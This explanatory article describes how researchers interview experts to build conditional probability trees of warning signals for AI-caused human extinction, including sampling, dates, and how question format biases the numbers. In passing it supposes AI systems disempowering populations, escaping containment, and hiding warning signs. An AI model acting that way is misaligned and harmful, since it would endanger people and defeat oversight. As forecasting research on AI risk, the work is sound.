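# Interviewing Experts to Trace Paths to AI Catastrophe: Method and Pitfalls

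## What the interviews produce and why anyone runs them

Researchers who study the risk of catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI) sometimes interview experts one at a time, for about an hour each, and ask which events in the coming decades would most change their estimate of that risk. The interviewer records the expert's starting probability, a few events with dates, and the probability the expert would hold after each event, then draws the answers as a branching diagram. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a group that studies forecasting and how to make it useful, is the fullest worked example. It describes 24 such interviews on whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and the researchers published their script, their questions and a list of what went wrong. Most of the direct evidence on how well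 the method works comes from this small study.

The interviews respond to a difficulty with long-range forecasts. Someone who predicts next month's inflation soon learns how good the prediction was, but someone who gives AI-caused extinction by 2100 a probability of 5% does not, and if the extinction happens, nobody will be left to score the forecast. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, treat this as a trade-off between rigor and relevance. Questions that settle within a year or two permit strict scoring, but people can reasonably doubt that they bear on extinction, while the questions that plainly matter may take decades to settle. The paper proposes searching for short-range questions with strong links to the long-range one.

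Argument has done little to close the gap. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters (generalists with a proven record on short-range questions) discussed threats to humanity for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI in the long run, and neither group changed the other's views much. Since four months of discussion had so little effect, it makes sense to ask each person in advance what observation would change their mind.

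Experts may also need an interviewer's help to express what they know. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*, an online essay on a closely related technique, suggests that top forecasters often outdo domain experts, despite having shallower knowledge, because they are better at expressing what they know. If this conjecture is right, an interviewer who helps an expert explain their thinking may recover knowledge that a bare request for a number would miss.

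### The terms, and a small example

In a *semi-structured interview*, the interviewer asks a fixed list of questions but is free to follow up. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), for example, the interviewer asked every participant 14 core questions and followed up where an answer needed clarifying. One core question was which milestones might indicate a rapid acceleration of AI, and the follow-up questions were about whether anyone could observe them.

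The *ultimate question*, U, is the far-off yes/no outcome the interview is about. In the FRI study, it was whether the human population would fall below 5,000 at any time before 2100, with AI as a proximate cause. The expert's *baseline probability*, P(U), is their all-things-considered probability of that outcome before they discuss any earlier events. A *warning signal*, c, is an earlier event that would change that probability. A *conditional probability* is the probability of one event given that another has happened, so P(U|c) is the probability of U if the signal occurs. A *conditional tree* is a diagram of nodes leading to the ultimate question, with a probability on each branch. Each *node* marks a signal's place in the diagram and its date.

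McCaslin and colleagues introduce the idea with an infection. In their made-up figures, learning that a person has had a vaccine halves the probability that the person catches the disease, and learning next that the person has been exposed multiplies it by 3.5. Suppose that the ultimate question is whether Anna catches influenza by 31 March, and that a forecaster who knows nothing else about her says 10%. Suppose also that the forecaster thinks it an even bet that Anna gets the vaccine by 1 November, and gives a vaccinated Anna a 20% chance of exposure by 1 February. The tree then looks like this:

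| What the forecaster has learned | Probability that Anna catches influenza |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10% |
| Vaccinated | 5% |
| Vaccinated, then exposed | 17.5% |
| Vaccinated, not exposed | about 1.9% |
| Not vaccinated | 15% |

The last two rows follow from the others. The baseline has to equal the average of the branches, weighted by how likely each branch is:

P(U) = P(c) × P(U|c) + P(not c) × P(U|not c)

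If vaccination has an even chance and the probability is 5% with it, the probability without it must be 15%, because the two must average 10%. The same calculation for exposure gives 1.9% without exposure. *Coherence* means that a set of probabilities follows the rules of probability. The *update factor* is the ratio P(U|c)/P(U), which is 0.5 for the vaccine. The factor of 3.5 for exposure is relative to the 5% reached after vaccination. Relative to the original 10%, vaccination and exposure together multiply the probability by 1.75.

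People's probability estimates are often inconsistent, and the inconsistency can be instructive. In the essay on conditional forecasting, someone starts at 10% for U, thinks through a single related event, and finds that the more detailed estimates imply 13%. For example, a 40% chance of the event would give 13% if U is 25% likely when the event happens and 5% likely when it doesn't. The person now knows that the first estimate conflicts with the more detailed ones and can think about which to trust.

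A node is useful if the probability of catastrophe differs between its branches. In their 2022 proposal, Karger and colleagues drew two trees for an AI catastrophe by 2070. One branched first on a test of AI programming skill and then on economic growth, and the probability of catastrophe at its four endpoints ranged from 1% to 20%. The other branched first on whether the Red Sox would win the World Series, and the rest of the tree was the same either way. A good signal also needs a fair chance of happening. A Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo would greatly raise anyone's fear of nuclear extinction, but the three researchers put its prior probability below one in 100,000. Naval skirmishes in the South China Sea are much more likely but barely change the long-run risk, so the useful signals lie somewhere between these two examples.

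### One path through the tree

The default FRI interview was one-on-one and lasted about 60 minutes. It aimed to trace one plausible path of increasingly strong signs of AI risk at three successive dates before 2100. The interviewer explained the exercise, asked for the baseline probability, spent most of the hour on the nodes and closed with a few general questions. Each node after the first was set in a world where the earlier signals had already occurred. Occasionally the interviewer asked for signals of falling risk instead, such as when the expert had started from a very high probability. McCaslin and colleagues found that interviewees could learn what they needed to know about the trees in about ten minutes.

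An hour-long interview therefore produces one branch of a tree. Three yes/no nodes have eight possible combinations of answers, and the interview follows only the one in which every signal occurs. This saves a lot of effort. *Designing a Bayesian Network for Preventive Maintenance from Expert Opinions* (2009), which is about models of machine failure, explains that fully describing just one event that depends on three others takes eight conditional probabilities, and that the task soon becomes impossible for the experts. FRI once tried the complete version in a spreadsheet, with four signals and all sixteen combinations of their outcomes, but gave the task only to superforecasters because it was so laborious.

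The shortcut leaves the other branches blank. The probability of extinction can rise at every node on a path even if the expert's baseline is low, because the expert may think it unlikely that all three signals will occur. For example, Anna's probability reaches 17.5% on one branch, but the forecaster gives that branch a one in ten chance of occurring.

### Signals are evidence, and need not be causes

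A link between two nodes in these trees records only that learning of one event would change the expert's probability for another. McCaslin and colleagues state that a link may be causal but does not have to be, and that their interviewers neither restricted experts to causal links nor probed for them. A path through a tree therefore need not be a sequence in which each event causes the next.

The influenza example shows the difference. A receipt for cough syrup in Anna's pocket raises the probability that she is ill, but the syrup didn't make her ill. Even the vaccine's factor of one half may reflect both the protection the vaccine gives and the habits of people who choose to have it. If careful people get vaccinated more often, vaccinating someone picked at random would cut that person's risk by less than half, even though the forecaster's conditional probability was correct.

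With AI, what an event shows about the risk and how it affects the risk can point in opposite directions. Experts in the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) study judged extinction more than twice as likely with a certain kind of "warning shot" by 2030 as without it. In this warning shot, AI systems would shut a substantial share of a country's people out of their assets, elections, movement, internet access, housing or jobs. Will Aldred, commenting on FRI's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, found this surprising. He wrote that a warning shot is evidence that AI is dangerous, but that it might also lower the risk by frightening governments and companies into taking it seriously. He added that the most dangerous systems would probably be good at giving no warning.

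The institute conceded in its reply that only four to six experts had forecast on each node, and that an earlier FRI project had produced the opposite result. In that project, participants who were worried about AI, many of them the same people, considered warning shots that killed many people or did great damage. They said these would lower their probability of catastrophe, mostly for Aldred's reason. The institute offered the different wording and the tiny samples as possible explanations. Readers can't tell from either figure how much of the change comes from what the event reveals and how much from what people would do in response, because no interviewer asked for the two separately.

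So a signal that raises the probability of extinction is not always worth preventing. Suppressing a warning shot would hide the danger without reducing it. Conditional forecasts can also mislead about policies. Karger and colleagues give the example of a steep carbon tax, which might work well but look useless in a conditional forecast because governments would adopt it only once Florida was under water. To learn what a policy would do, they recommend asking how the risk would change if the policy took effect immediately, regardless of politics.

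### Where the method comes from

The interview descends from *probability encoding*, the practice of turning a person's judgment about an uncertain quantity into numbers for use in a decision. In *Probability Encoding in Decision Analysis*, Spetzler and Staël Von Holstein (1975) described how their group at Stanford Research Institute used trained interviewers and structured conversations designed to reduce bias. An earlier conference version, which Howard and Matheson (1984) reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*, divides the interview into five phases. The interviewer establishes rapport and looks for motives to distort the answers, defines the quantity, gets the subject to examine the basis of the judgment, elicits the numbers, and checks that the subject believes them. Spetzler and Staël Von Holstein distrusted questionnaires because they can't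 detect a bias and adapt to it, and wanted an analyst present even for subjects trained in statistics.

*A Manual for Encoding Probability Distributions* (Staël von Holstein and Matheson, 1978) defines information as anything that causes a person to change a probability assignment, which is nearly the definition of a warning signal. But an analyst encoding probabilities for next year's sales wanted the probabilities themselves, because a decision maker needed them. A conditional tree interview uses probabilities mainly to find out which events matter.

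The diagram comes from Bayesian networks, which represent events as points joined by probabilistic links. McCaslin and colleagues call their trees a simplified kind. People who build full networks from expert judgment have long complained about how hard it is to get the numbers. For a model of cancer treatment, van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues (2013), in *How to Elicit Many Probabilities*, devised a faster procedure in which experts marked a scale labelled with both words and figures. Druzdzel (2013), in *Elicitation of Probabilities for Belief Networks*, proposed accepting whatever experts were willing to state, including purely qualitative remarks, and converting it into constraints on the probabilities. *Conditional Trees* instead asks for far fewer numbers. Like *Customised Structural Elicitation* (2018), it advises settling in ordinary language what the events are and how they connect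 before asking how probable anything is.

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe for Risk and Decision Analysis* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) also maps routes to an AI catastrophe, but it draws on published literature instead of interviews. It uses a *fault tree*, an engineering diagram that starts from a disaster and works down through the combinations of failures that could produce it. Six conditions must all hold for the catastrophe to occur, including that someone builds an AI able to improve itself, that containment fails, and that human attempts to make its goals safe fail. Preventing any one of the six would therefore prevent the catastrophe. This is a much stronger claim than a conditional tree makes about its nodes, and it suits a reader who wants to know where to intervene. Barrett and Baum put no probabilities on the model because they judged many of the quantities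 too uncertain, and in places they could not say whether two safety measures were both necessary or either would be enough. They suggested using the model to identify precursor events to monitor. Interviewers look for such events by asking experts directly, and they also quantify how much each event would matter to the expert who named it.

### What to do with a finished tree

The main use of a finished tree is to decide what to forecast and what to watch. Popular questions on public forecasting sites are often there because the events themselves are important, and the sites don't deliberately look for the questions that would be most informative about some later outcome. McCaslin and colleagues use climate change to illustrate the alternative. Knowing the average global temperature in 2040 would help forecast whether more than two billion people will die or be displaced by 2100, though it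 would not settle the question. The AI interviews are meant to find questions whose answers would help forecast extinction in the same way. A team then rewrites each loosely worded signal as a question with conditions that settle it yes or no, a step known as *operationalization*, and other forecasters judge how informative the answer would be.

Comparing two experts' trees can also show where the experts differ. They may disagree about how likely an event is, or agree on that but disagree about what it would mean. Sometimes one expert has never considered an event that the other treats as decisive.

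A tree is meant to identify signals, not to estimate the risk. The interviewer needs a baseline probability to measure changes against, and the FRI guide suggests telling anyone who worries about the exact definition of U that forecasting it is not a goal. The researchers found their experts through recommendations and did not expect them to represent the field, so the average baseline would mainly describe those particular people. The signals depend less on the baseline. An expert who starts at 2% and one who starts at 40% can both say that the same event would double their probability, and both would then have reason to watch for it.

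## Deciding to interview, choosing experts and fixing dates

The 24 interviews in the FRI study took roughly 24 hours of the interviewees' time, but the project ran from May 2022 to October 2023. Three researchers conducted the interviews. A writing team of eight, including those three, turned the loosely worded signals into 75 forecasting questions, which forecasters then rated. McCaslin and colleagues name the labor cost as a primary limitation and think the full process best suits especially important, well-funded topics. Anyone planning such interviews should therefore first check whether another method would answer their question better or at lower cost.

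### Other ways to ask experts

Four other recent projects used different methods to question experts about AI risk. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) used a written survey. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) used open-ended interviews, without asking for conditional probabilities.

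| Format | Who took part | What each person gave | What came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi panel | 272 experts, of whom 214 finished | Three rounds of ratings, with reasons | Probabilities of five levels of harm, for 24 risks |
| Written survey | 111 of 1,090 people emailed | One questionnaire | Agreement with nine statements and familiarity with eight concepts |
| Adversarial collaboration | 11 skeptics and 11 worried participants | 25 to 100 hours over eight weeks | About 250 ideas for questions, 33 of them with quick forecasts and four with in-depth ones |
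| Open-ended interviews | 25 of 182 people invited | 40 to 60 minutes | Themes, and how many people raised each |
| Conditional tree interviews | 21 experts and three superforecasters | About 60 minutes | 75 questions, most with the interviewee's own estimate of how much the event would matter |

The Delphi panel is the best of these for comparing many risks at once. The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody adds new AI-specific safeguards. Seeing other people's reasons between rounds also helps clear up disagreements caused only by misread definitions. But the organizers chose the 24 categories in advance and did not ask the experts which events would change their estimates. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have pictured different routes to the same level of harm. Their category for weapons and cyberattacks,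 for example, covers both a state's autonomous weapons program and a lone attacker with off-the-shelf tools. An interviewer can ask which of these an expert has in mind and what its first sign would be.

Interviewees, on the other hand, don't hear from one another. The FRI researchers tried to make up for this by asking people to rank other interviewees' signals, but dropped the idea because it took too long.

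A written survey costs little per person and suits someone who wants to know how common a view is. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 42% agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is too far away to be worth worrying about. Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists. If the same people answered both questions, at least 19% agreed with both statements. They may have had a good reason, such as expecting a catastrophe from weaker systems, but they could not explain it on the form. Field also needed interviews to write the survey, because he took its nine statements from the main objections in 42 transcripts of interviews another researcher, Vael Gates, had with AI experts.

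Open-ended interviews bring out people's reasons. Many of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed expected companies to reserve AI systems that can do AI research for internal use. Twelve mentioned protecting a competitive advantage, and ten mentioned a shortage of computing power. These counts show how often a reason came up, but not how much it mattered to the people who gave it. Similarly, 20 of the 25 participants called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks, but this doesn't show whether seeing it happen would double a participant's probability of catastrophe or barely change it. Asking for a probability before and after the event would answer this. If nobody yet knows which events are worth asking about, open-ended interviews may still be the better place to start.

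The adversarial collaboration took far more of the participants' time than the other formats. Its 22 participants each spent at least 25 hours on it, or at least 550 hours in total, and the organizers also moderated about 35 one-hour calls. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, one of the best questions the participants found would close only about 5% of the gap between the skeptics and the worried group when it is settled in 2030. The skeptics' median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%, partly because of outside events such as governments' growing interest in AI risk.

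This is little result for the effort if the aim is agreement, but it is more useful for understanding a disagreement. Each side could summarize the other's arguments well by the end, so simple misunderstanding is unlikely to explain why they still disagreed. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars from other such collaborations reported that they or their adversary had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave answers that the researchers classed as "complicated".

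One format can also supply questions or raters for another. Participants in the collaboration considered questions that experts had proposed in the tree interviews, and the eight superforecasters who later rated the tree questions had all taken part in the collaboration.

### Experts would rather talk than rate

The experts in the FRI study were willing to be interviewed but much less willing to rate the questions that resulted. Rating a question means reading its exact terms, estimating how likely the event is, and estimating the probability of extinction if it happens. The researchers asked superforecasters to spend about 20 minutes on each of 13 questions, or more than four hours in all, but let experts choose between three questions and six. Eleven experts took part, so each question received only a handful of expert ratings, even though the researchers paid a fixed sum for completing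 the survey.

To help cut the 75 questions down to 13, the researchers asked five colleagues and collaborators who knew the worried experts well to choose on the experts' behalf. When the experts rated the questions themselves, they did not find the stand-ins' choices more informative than the others. Guessing what experts would say seems a poor substitute for asking them, although the sample was tiny.

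An organizer who wants experts' ratings would do well to ask for them in the invitation, when people are deciding how much time to give. Asking fewer questions would also help. McCaslin and colleagues recommend collecting fewer signals per tree and writing up only one or two questions per interview, perhaps with help from language models or paid crowds.

### Whom to ask

McCaslin and colleagues wanted to hear from four groups of people, defined by whether they expected transformative AI or AGI within 30 years and whether they put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 above or below 10%. They wanted to cover people who would look for different evidence. Someone who fears AGI and expects it in ten years will probably watch for different events than someone who doesn't fear it and expects it in 50.

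The researchers found their experts by *snowball sampling*, in which the first contacts suggest further people. Those first contacts came from the study's funders and the researchers' networks. Most of the experts had worked directly on AI risk, and 13 of the 21 held senior positions, such as professor or director of an organization.

Thirteen of the 21 experts put the risk of extinction above 10%, and only one put it below 1%, whereas the median expert in Karger and colleagues' tournament said 3%. The interviewers never asked directly when people expected transformative AI, but the conversations suggested that the more worried experts generally expected it sooner. So the sample leaned heavily towards one of the four groups, people with short timelines and high estimates of the risk. To get some low estimates, the researchers added three superforecasters who had been especially active in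 the tournament and put the risk below 10%.

Snowball sampling tends to produce this kind of skew because people recommend colleagues they know and respect, who often share their views. In Field's survey, participants rated the statement that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated on a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement). AI safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. The survey included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship program, so the exact figures don't mean much. Still, a chain of recommendations that starts among safety researchers could easily grow long without reaching an academic who thinks the risks are overstated.

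Field and colleagues took more precautions. They asked participants to recommend people who might disagree with them or have a different perspective, and only ten of their 25 interviewees came through recommendations and personal networks. They found another seven by searching the literature, including critiques of the idea that AI could rapidly improve itself, and eight through conference workshops. This took 182 invitations, but selection bias remained. A search for "recursive self-improvement" mostly finds papers by people who think the subject is worth writing about, which may partly explain why so many interviewees called it an urgent risk.

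At the end of some interviews, the FRI interviewers asked a similar scripted question about which people or perspectives the expert disagreed with but respected. The guide recommends this as a possible way to find more interviewees, though its writer could not remember whether it had ever led to one. Asking by email before the interview would leave more time to follow up the names.

The three superforecasters were a limited remedy, because any difference between their signals and the experts' could come from their lower estimate of the risk, their training in forecasting or their more limited technical knowledge. Interviewing specialists who also consider the risk low would help to separate these explanations. The adversarial collaboration included two domain experts among its 11 skeptics, but organizers have to look for such people deliberately.

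### What a skewed sample is good for

The research group AI Impacts faced the same problem in its *Interviews on the strength of the evidence for AI risk claims*. Everyone interviewed was worried about AI and spent at least part of their working time trying to reduce the risk. The organizers point out in their notes that these people know the evidence well but also have an incentive to see it as strong. They advise readers to treat the interviews as evidence for the claims about AI risk, not as an unbiased review.

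For conditional tree interviews, a group of worried specialists is well suited to finding signals, because they have thought at length about how a catastrophe might unfold. A good signal is useful even if only one person in 24 thinks of it, and others can check its value by rating it. But the group is no use as a poll, because the share of the 21 experts with estimates above 10% mostly reflects who had recommended whom.

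The skew also affects which signals experts name. Fifteen of the 21 experts named signals to do with alignment, meaning whether AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Ten named concrete harms, such as AI causing deaths or financial damage, and so did all three superforecasters. Similarly, in the adversarial collaboration, the questions that mattered most to the worried group tended to be about alignment, while those that mattered most to the skeptics tended to be about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. If McCaslin and colleagues had interviewed more skeptics, their list would probably have contained more signals about those topics, so the number of alignment questions on it doesn't measure how important alignment is. An organizer needs to interview skeptics to find events that would persuade them.

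### Defining the outcome

Along with its threshold of 5,000 survivors, the FRI study counted AI as a cause if the deaths would not have happened, or would have been extremely unlikely, without substantial involvement of AI within the year before the event. The researchers took this wording from the tournament, so some interviewees had already made a forecast using it.

Any such definition handles some cases awkwardly. A disaster that leaves 50,000 survivors does not count, and neither does a future in which billions of people survive under permanent AI control. On a strict reading, if an AI helped design a pathogen and someone released it two years later, that might not count either.

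The choice of which outcome to ask about has a large effect on the estimates. In the tournament, the median AI expert gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 but a 3% chance of extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%. Rosenberg and colleagues found a similar difference when they asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years. The skeptics' median was 1%, about eight times their final figure for existential catastrophe, which required either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

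Saeri and colleagues used a much lower threshold, which included outcomes such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Their panel gave the highest-rated risk a 21.5% chance of reaching that threshold within five years, whereas forecasts of catastrophe in earlier tournaments ranged from 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. The difference in thresholds explains some of this gap, since one of those tournaments required 800 million deaths, but people who volunteer for a study of AI risks may also be more worried than most.

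The outcome also affects which events count as good signals. Several skeptics in the adversarial collaboration argued that killing everyone is very hard, even for an AI that could kill a great many people. For them, an AI-caused disaster with a million deaths might greatly raise the probability of further disasters but hardly affect the probability of extinction. Before they start, organizers should therefore choose the outcome their readers care about, because they can't later convert signals for one outcome into signals for another. The FRI interviewers sometimes asked at the end how an expert's answers would change under a different definition, which takes little effort and shows how much the answers depend on the wording.

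Trying out the definition on a few people also helps. Saeri and colleagues asked six experts to think aloud while using a draft of their severity scale. They then raised the lower limit for a catastrophic financial loss from $10 billion to $100 billion, because some of the risks were already causing more than $10 billion in damage a year. But the level below still ended at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion now belonged to neither level, which a second trial might have caught.

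### Fixing the dates

The FRI researchers first asked everyone about 2030, 2050 and 2070, again to match the tournament. These years did not suit experts with short timelines. It makes little sense to ask someone who expects AI to overtake people in the mid-2030s, and humanity's fate to be clear soon afterwards, for warning signs in 2050 and 2070, because by then the catastrophe would either have happened or have become much less likely. Some interviews produced less useful material for this reason, so the researchers began to let participants propose their own years, with the original three as a default.

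People disagree so much about timing that no three dates could suit everyone. Participants in the adversarial collaboration estimated when AI would displace humans as the main force determining what happens in the future. The worried group's median answer was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450.

Personal dates make the trees harder to compare, however. Once experts could choose, their second signals ranged from 2035 to 2050 and their third from 2040 to 2070, so an event in 2040 could be the middle of one tree and the end of another. Probabilities also depend on how long an event has to happen. An expert who gives an event a 10% chance by 2030 and one who gives it a 40% chance by 2040 may agree completely. The same event may also be more alarming if it comes early, so even the update factors are not strictly comparable.

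McCaslin and colleagues advise using the same dates for everyone if the field broadly agrees on a timescale, and setting them separately for each person if it doesn't. A reasonable compromise would be to fix the first date for everyone and leave the later ones open. The FRI study came close to this, because most of the first signals were set in 2030 anyway. Comparable answers are also most useful for the first date, because forecasters will be able to check those answers soonest. Saeri and colleagues chose five years for their panel because it was short enough for experts to draw on visible trends but long enough for AI to advance suddenly.

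The dates chosen for an interview can become outdated. In the 2022 tournament, experts expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and superforecasters expected it in 2035. An experimental OpenAI model achieved a gold-medal score in 2025, so an interviewer who had recorded this as a signal for 2030 would have had the answer five years early. Someone repeating the FRI interviews at the end of 2026 also has to choose between keeping 2030, which allows direct comparison with the old trees, and moving to a later year that gives events as much time as the original interviews did.

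The simplest precaution is to ask experts, before the interview, when they expect transformative AI. The question takes one line in an email, and the answer gives the interviewer a basis for suggesting dates. The FRI researchers could also have used the answers to tell which of their four groups each expert belonged to.

### The prize

The FRI interviewers told participants they would receive $1,000 if a question from their interview turned out to be one of the project's "highest value" questions. They did not have time to explain how anyone would measure this.

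The prize encouraged experts to look for informative events, which was the purpose of the interview, but a prize can also give experts a motive to distort their answers. The analysts who developed probability encoding in the 1970s looked for such motives before they asked for any numbers. An expert who doesn't know the scoring rule may exaggerate a change in probability, assuming that a larger one will look more valuable, or may name an event that is likely to impress the judges instead of one that would change the expert's own mind. Exaggerating would not have raised a question's score directly, since the scores came from other people's ratings, but the interviewees could not have known this.

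McCaslin and colleagues noticed that people tended to propose dramatic, unlikely events, and they suspect that their interview technique somewhat encouraged this. The prize may also have contributed, but there is no way to tell because every interviewee received the same offer. And $1,000 may have made little difference to professors and directors, who could earn more by consulting.

A flat fee avoids most of these problems because it pays for an expert's time whatever they say. The institute paid by the hour in the adversarial collaboration, for up to ten hours a week. If organizers offer a prize, they can at least add a sentence explaining that other people will rate the questions and that the expert's own probabilities will not affect the result.

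## Asking for the starting probability

The FRI interviewers asked for the baseline probability and wrote the answer on the diagram without asking for reasons. They discussed suitable dates and the main factors that might raise or lower the risk only afterward.

The interviewer asks for the starting probability first because every warning signal is measured against it. The interviewer also uses it to decide which kind of signal to ask for. If an expert starts at 90%, no event can multiply that probability by more than 1.11, so it makes more sense to ask what would lower it. The question also comes first because half an hour of talk about AI disasters would influence the answer.

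It is less obvious that the interviewer should not ask about the reasoning behind the starting probability. The analysts who developed probability encoding examined an expert's reasoning before asking for any numbers. But a tree interviewer needs only a reference point and has five to ten minutes for all the preliminaries, and an expert who has to defend a figure may become attached to it. It is also unclear whether reflection would improve the figure. In a podcast interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), FRI's research director said that researchers don't yet know whether quick or careful answers are better when an event is very unlikely.

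A quick question works best with people who settled on a probability of extinction long ago. Someone who has never estimated one will have to invent it on the spot, and the interviewer should note this next to the answer.

### Getting a single, unconditional figure

Some experts don't want to give a number. McCaslin and colleagues suggest telling them that a rough or provisional figure is enough, that nobody will hold them to it, and that it serves only as a baseline for the exercise. The interviewer should still press for a single figure.

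Words are a poor substitute for a numerical probability. Karger recalled a journalist asking Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, how likely AI was to cause human extinction. Khan said she had to be an optimist. When the journalist asked whether that meant zero, she said it was perhaps 15%. An interviewer who had recorded only "optimist" would probably have guessed a much lower number.

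A wide range is nearly as bad. Suppose an expert will say only that the probability is between 0.1% and 50%, and later says that a certain event would bring it to 20%. The event multiplies the risk by 200 if the baseline was 0.1%, but cuts it by more than half if the baseline was 50%, so the interviewer can't tell whether the event is bad news. Taking the middle of the range doesn't help, because there is more than one way to find it. The ordinary average is about 25%, which makes the event mildly reassuring. The geometric mean, which is often better for quantities that vary by factors of ten, is about 2.2%, which makes the event a ninefold increase in risk.

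One such answer can spoil the results for a whole group. To diagram the experts' views, McCaslin and colleagues averaged the experts' update factors and multiplied the result by the group's average baseline of 17%. If four experts had an update factor of 2 and a fifth had a factor of 200, the average would be about 42, and the diagram would show a probability of more than 700%.

Experts may also attach a condition to their answer. According to the FRI guide, a common form is that the bad outcome is very probable if we do nothing from now on. The interviewer should not accept this as a baseline. Suppose an expert puts the risk at 60% if nobody acts and 4% if people do act, and thinks there is a 25% chance that nobody will. The all-things-considered probability is then

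0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 4% = 18%

Suppose the interviewer writes down 60%, which assumes that nobody acts, when the true baseline is 18%. If the expert later says that some event would raise the overall risk to 36%, the recorded update factor is 0.6 instead of 2, so an event that doubles the risk seems to reduce it. If the expert instead goes on assuming that nobody acts, news that governments had given up on regulating AI would seem to change nothing, because the 60% already assumes it, although the same news could more than triple the 18% baseline.

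A bad baseline will make every comparison with the starting probability wrong. It won't affect the step from the first signal to the second, which compares two later answers, as long as the expert gave both on the same assumptions.

When an expert gives a conditional answer, the interviewer can ask how likely the condition is and what the risk would be without it, then calculate the weighted average and ask the expert whether it sounds right. This takes about a minute and still uses the expert's first answer.

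If a question includes a condition, the interviewer can't work out the expert's overall probability from the answer alone. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of people who attended a talk at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. After the talk, 89 participants gave a median probability of 70% for extinction or severe disempowerment resulting from unimpeded AI development. Someone who is confident that governments will impede AI development could give that answer and still think the overall risk is low.

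### Percentages and odds

Even a single, unconditional probability can depend heavily on how the interviewer asks for it. In a survey of the public that accompanied FRI's 2022 tournament, researchers asked 912 college graduates for the probabilities of several catastrophes as percentages. They then went back to the same group, showed them the probabilities of some familiar events, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The table compares the median answers with those from the tournament.

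| Who answered, and how | Human extinction by 2100, any cause | Human extinction by 2100, caused by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 0.38% |
| Domain experts | 6% | 3% |
| Public, in percentages | 5% | 2% |
| Public, as "1 in X" with examples | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |

People who cite this result usually mention the drop in the probability of extinction from any cause, from 5% to 1 in 15 million, a factor of 750,000. For extinction caused by AI, the outcome in the tree interviews, the factor was 600,000.

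The public's first answers looked reasonable because they fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts. Karger said anyone who trusts the experts' figures should hesitate, because people who first gave similar figures later reduced them enormously.

However, the researchers changed two things at once, so the survey can't show how much of the drop came from the number format and how much from the examples. A critic commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* emphasized the format, arguing that people mostly see odds used for rare events, such as winning the lottery, and percentages used for events such as elections, where the chances are usually between 5% and 95%. A 0.1% chance therefore sounds low, while one in a thousand sounds high, although they are equal.

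The examples matter too. They ranged from a coin landing tails (1 in 2) to death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). When the researchers later removed the rarest examples, several people chose the lowest probability left. Karger was unsure how to interpret this. These people may have had little idea what the numbers meant, or they may have used the bottom of the list to say the risk was very small. Being asked a second time may also have suggested to some that their first answer was too high.

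*Experimental Tests of Risk Ladders in the Elicitation of Perceived Likelihood* (2015) helps to separate the two causes. In three experiments, people estimated the likelihood of various hazards in formats such as "1 in x" and "x in 100,000". The format strongly affected their estimates. Showing them comparison risks did not weaken this effect, but it tended to reduce gross overestimates of rare events, and to change estimates of more likely events less. So both causes are real, and an interviewer can't cancel the effect of the format by supplying examples. Nobody knows how much each cause contributed to the drop in the FRI survey. Another commenter on FRI's announcement suggested testing this by asking some people for percentages after showing them rare events, and others for odds after showing them everyday events such as the roll of a die.

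### Whether experts are immune

An FRI employee, writing in a personal capacity, replied to the critic that the format probably affected the tournament's participants less than it affected the public, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are more fluent with probabilities. The critic agreed that the effect would be smaller, but argued that even if it were a thousand times smaller among superforecasters than among the public, it could still change their estimates by a factor of several hundred.

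Slovic and Monahan (1994), in *Probability, Danger, and Coercion*, asked 137 forensic clinicians to read short descriptions of eight imaginary patients and estimate how likely each was to harm someone within three years. About half of the clinicians used a scale from 0 to 100% in steps of ten. The others used a scale with extra options for small probabilities, such as 1 in 1,000 and 2%, and a single option for everything above 40%. The average answer was 41% on the first scale and 19% on the second. Among members of the public, most of them students, the averages had been 44% and 12%, so experience reduced the effect of the scale only modestly. When Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000), in *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, repeated the exercise with summaries of real cases, the choice of scale again affected the clinicians' answers.

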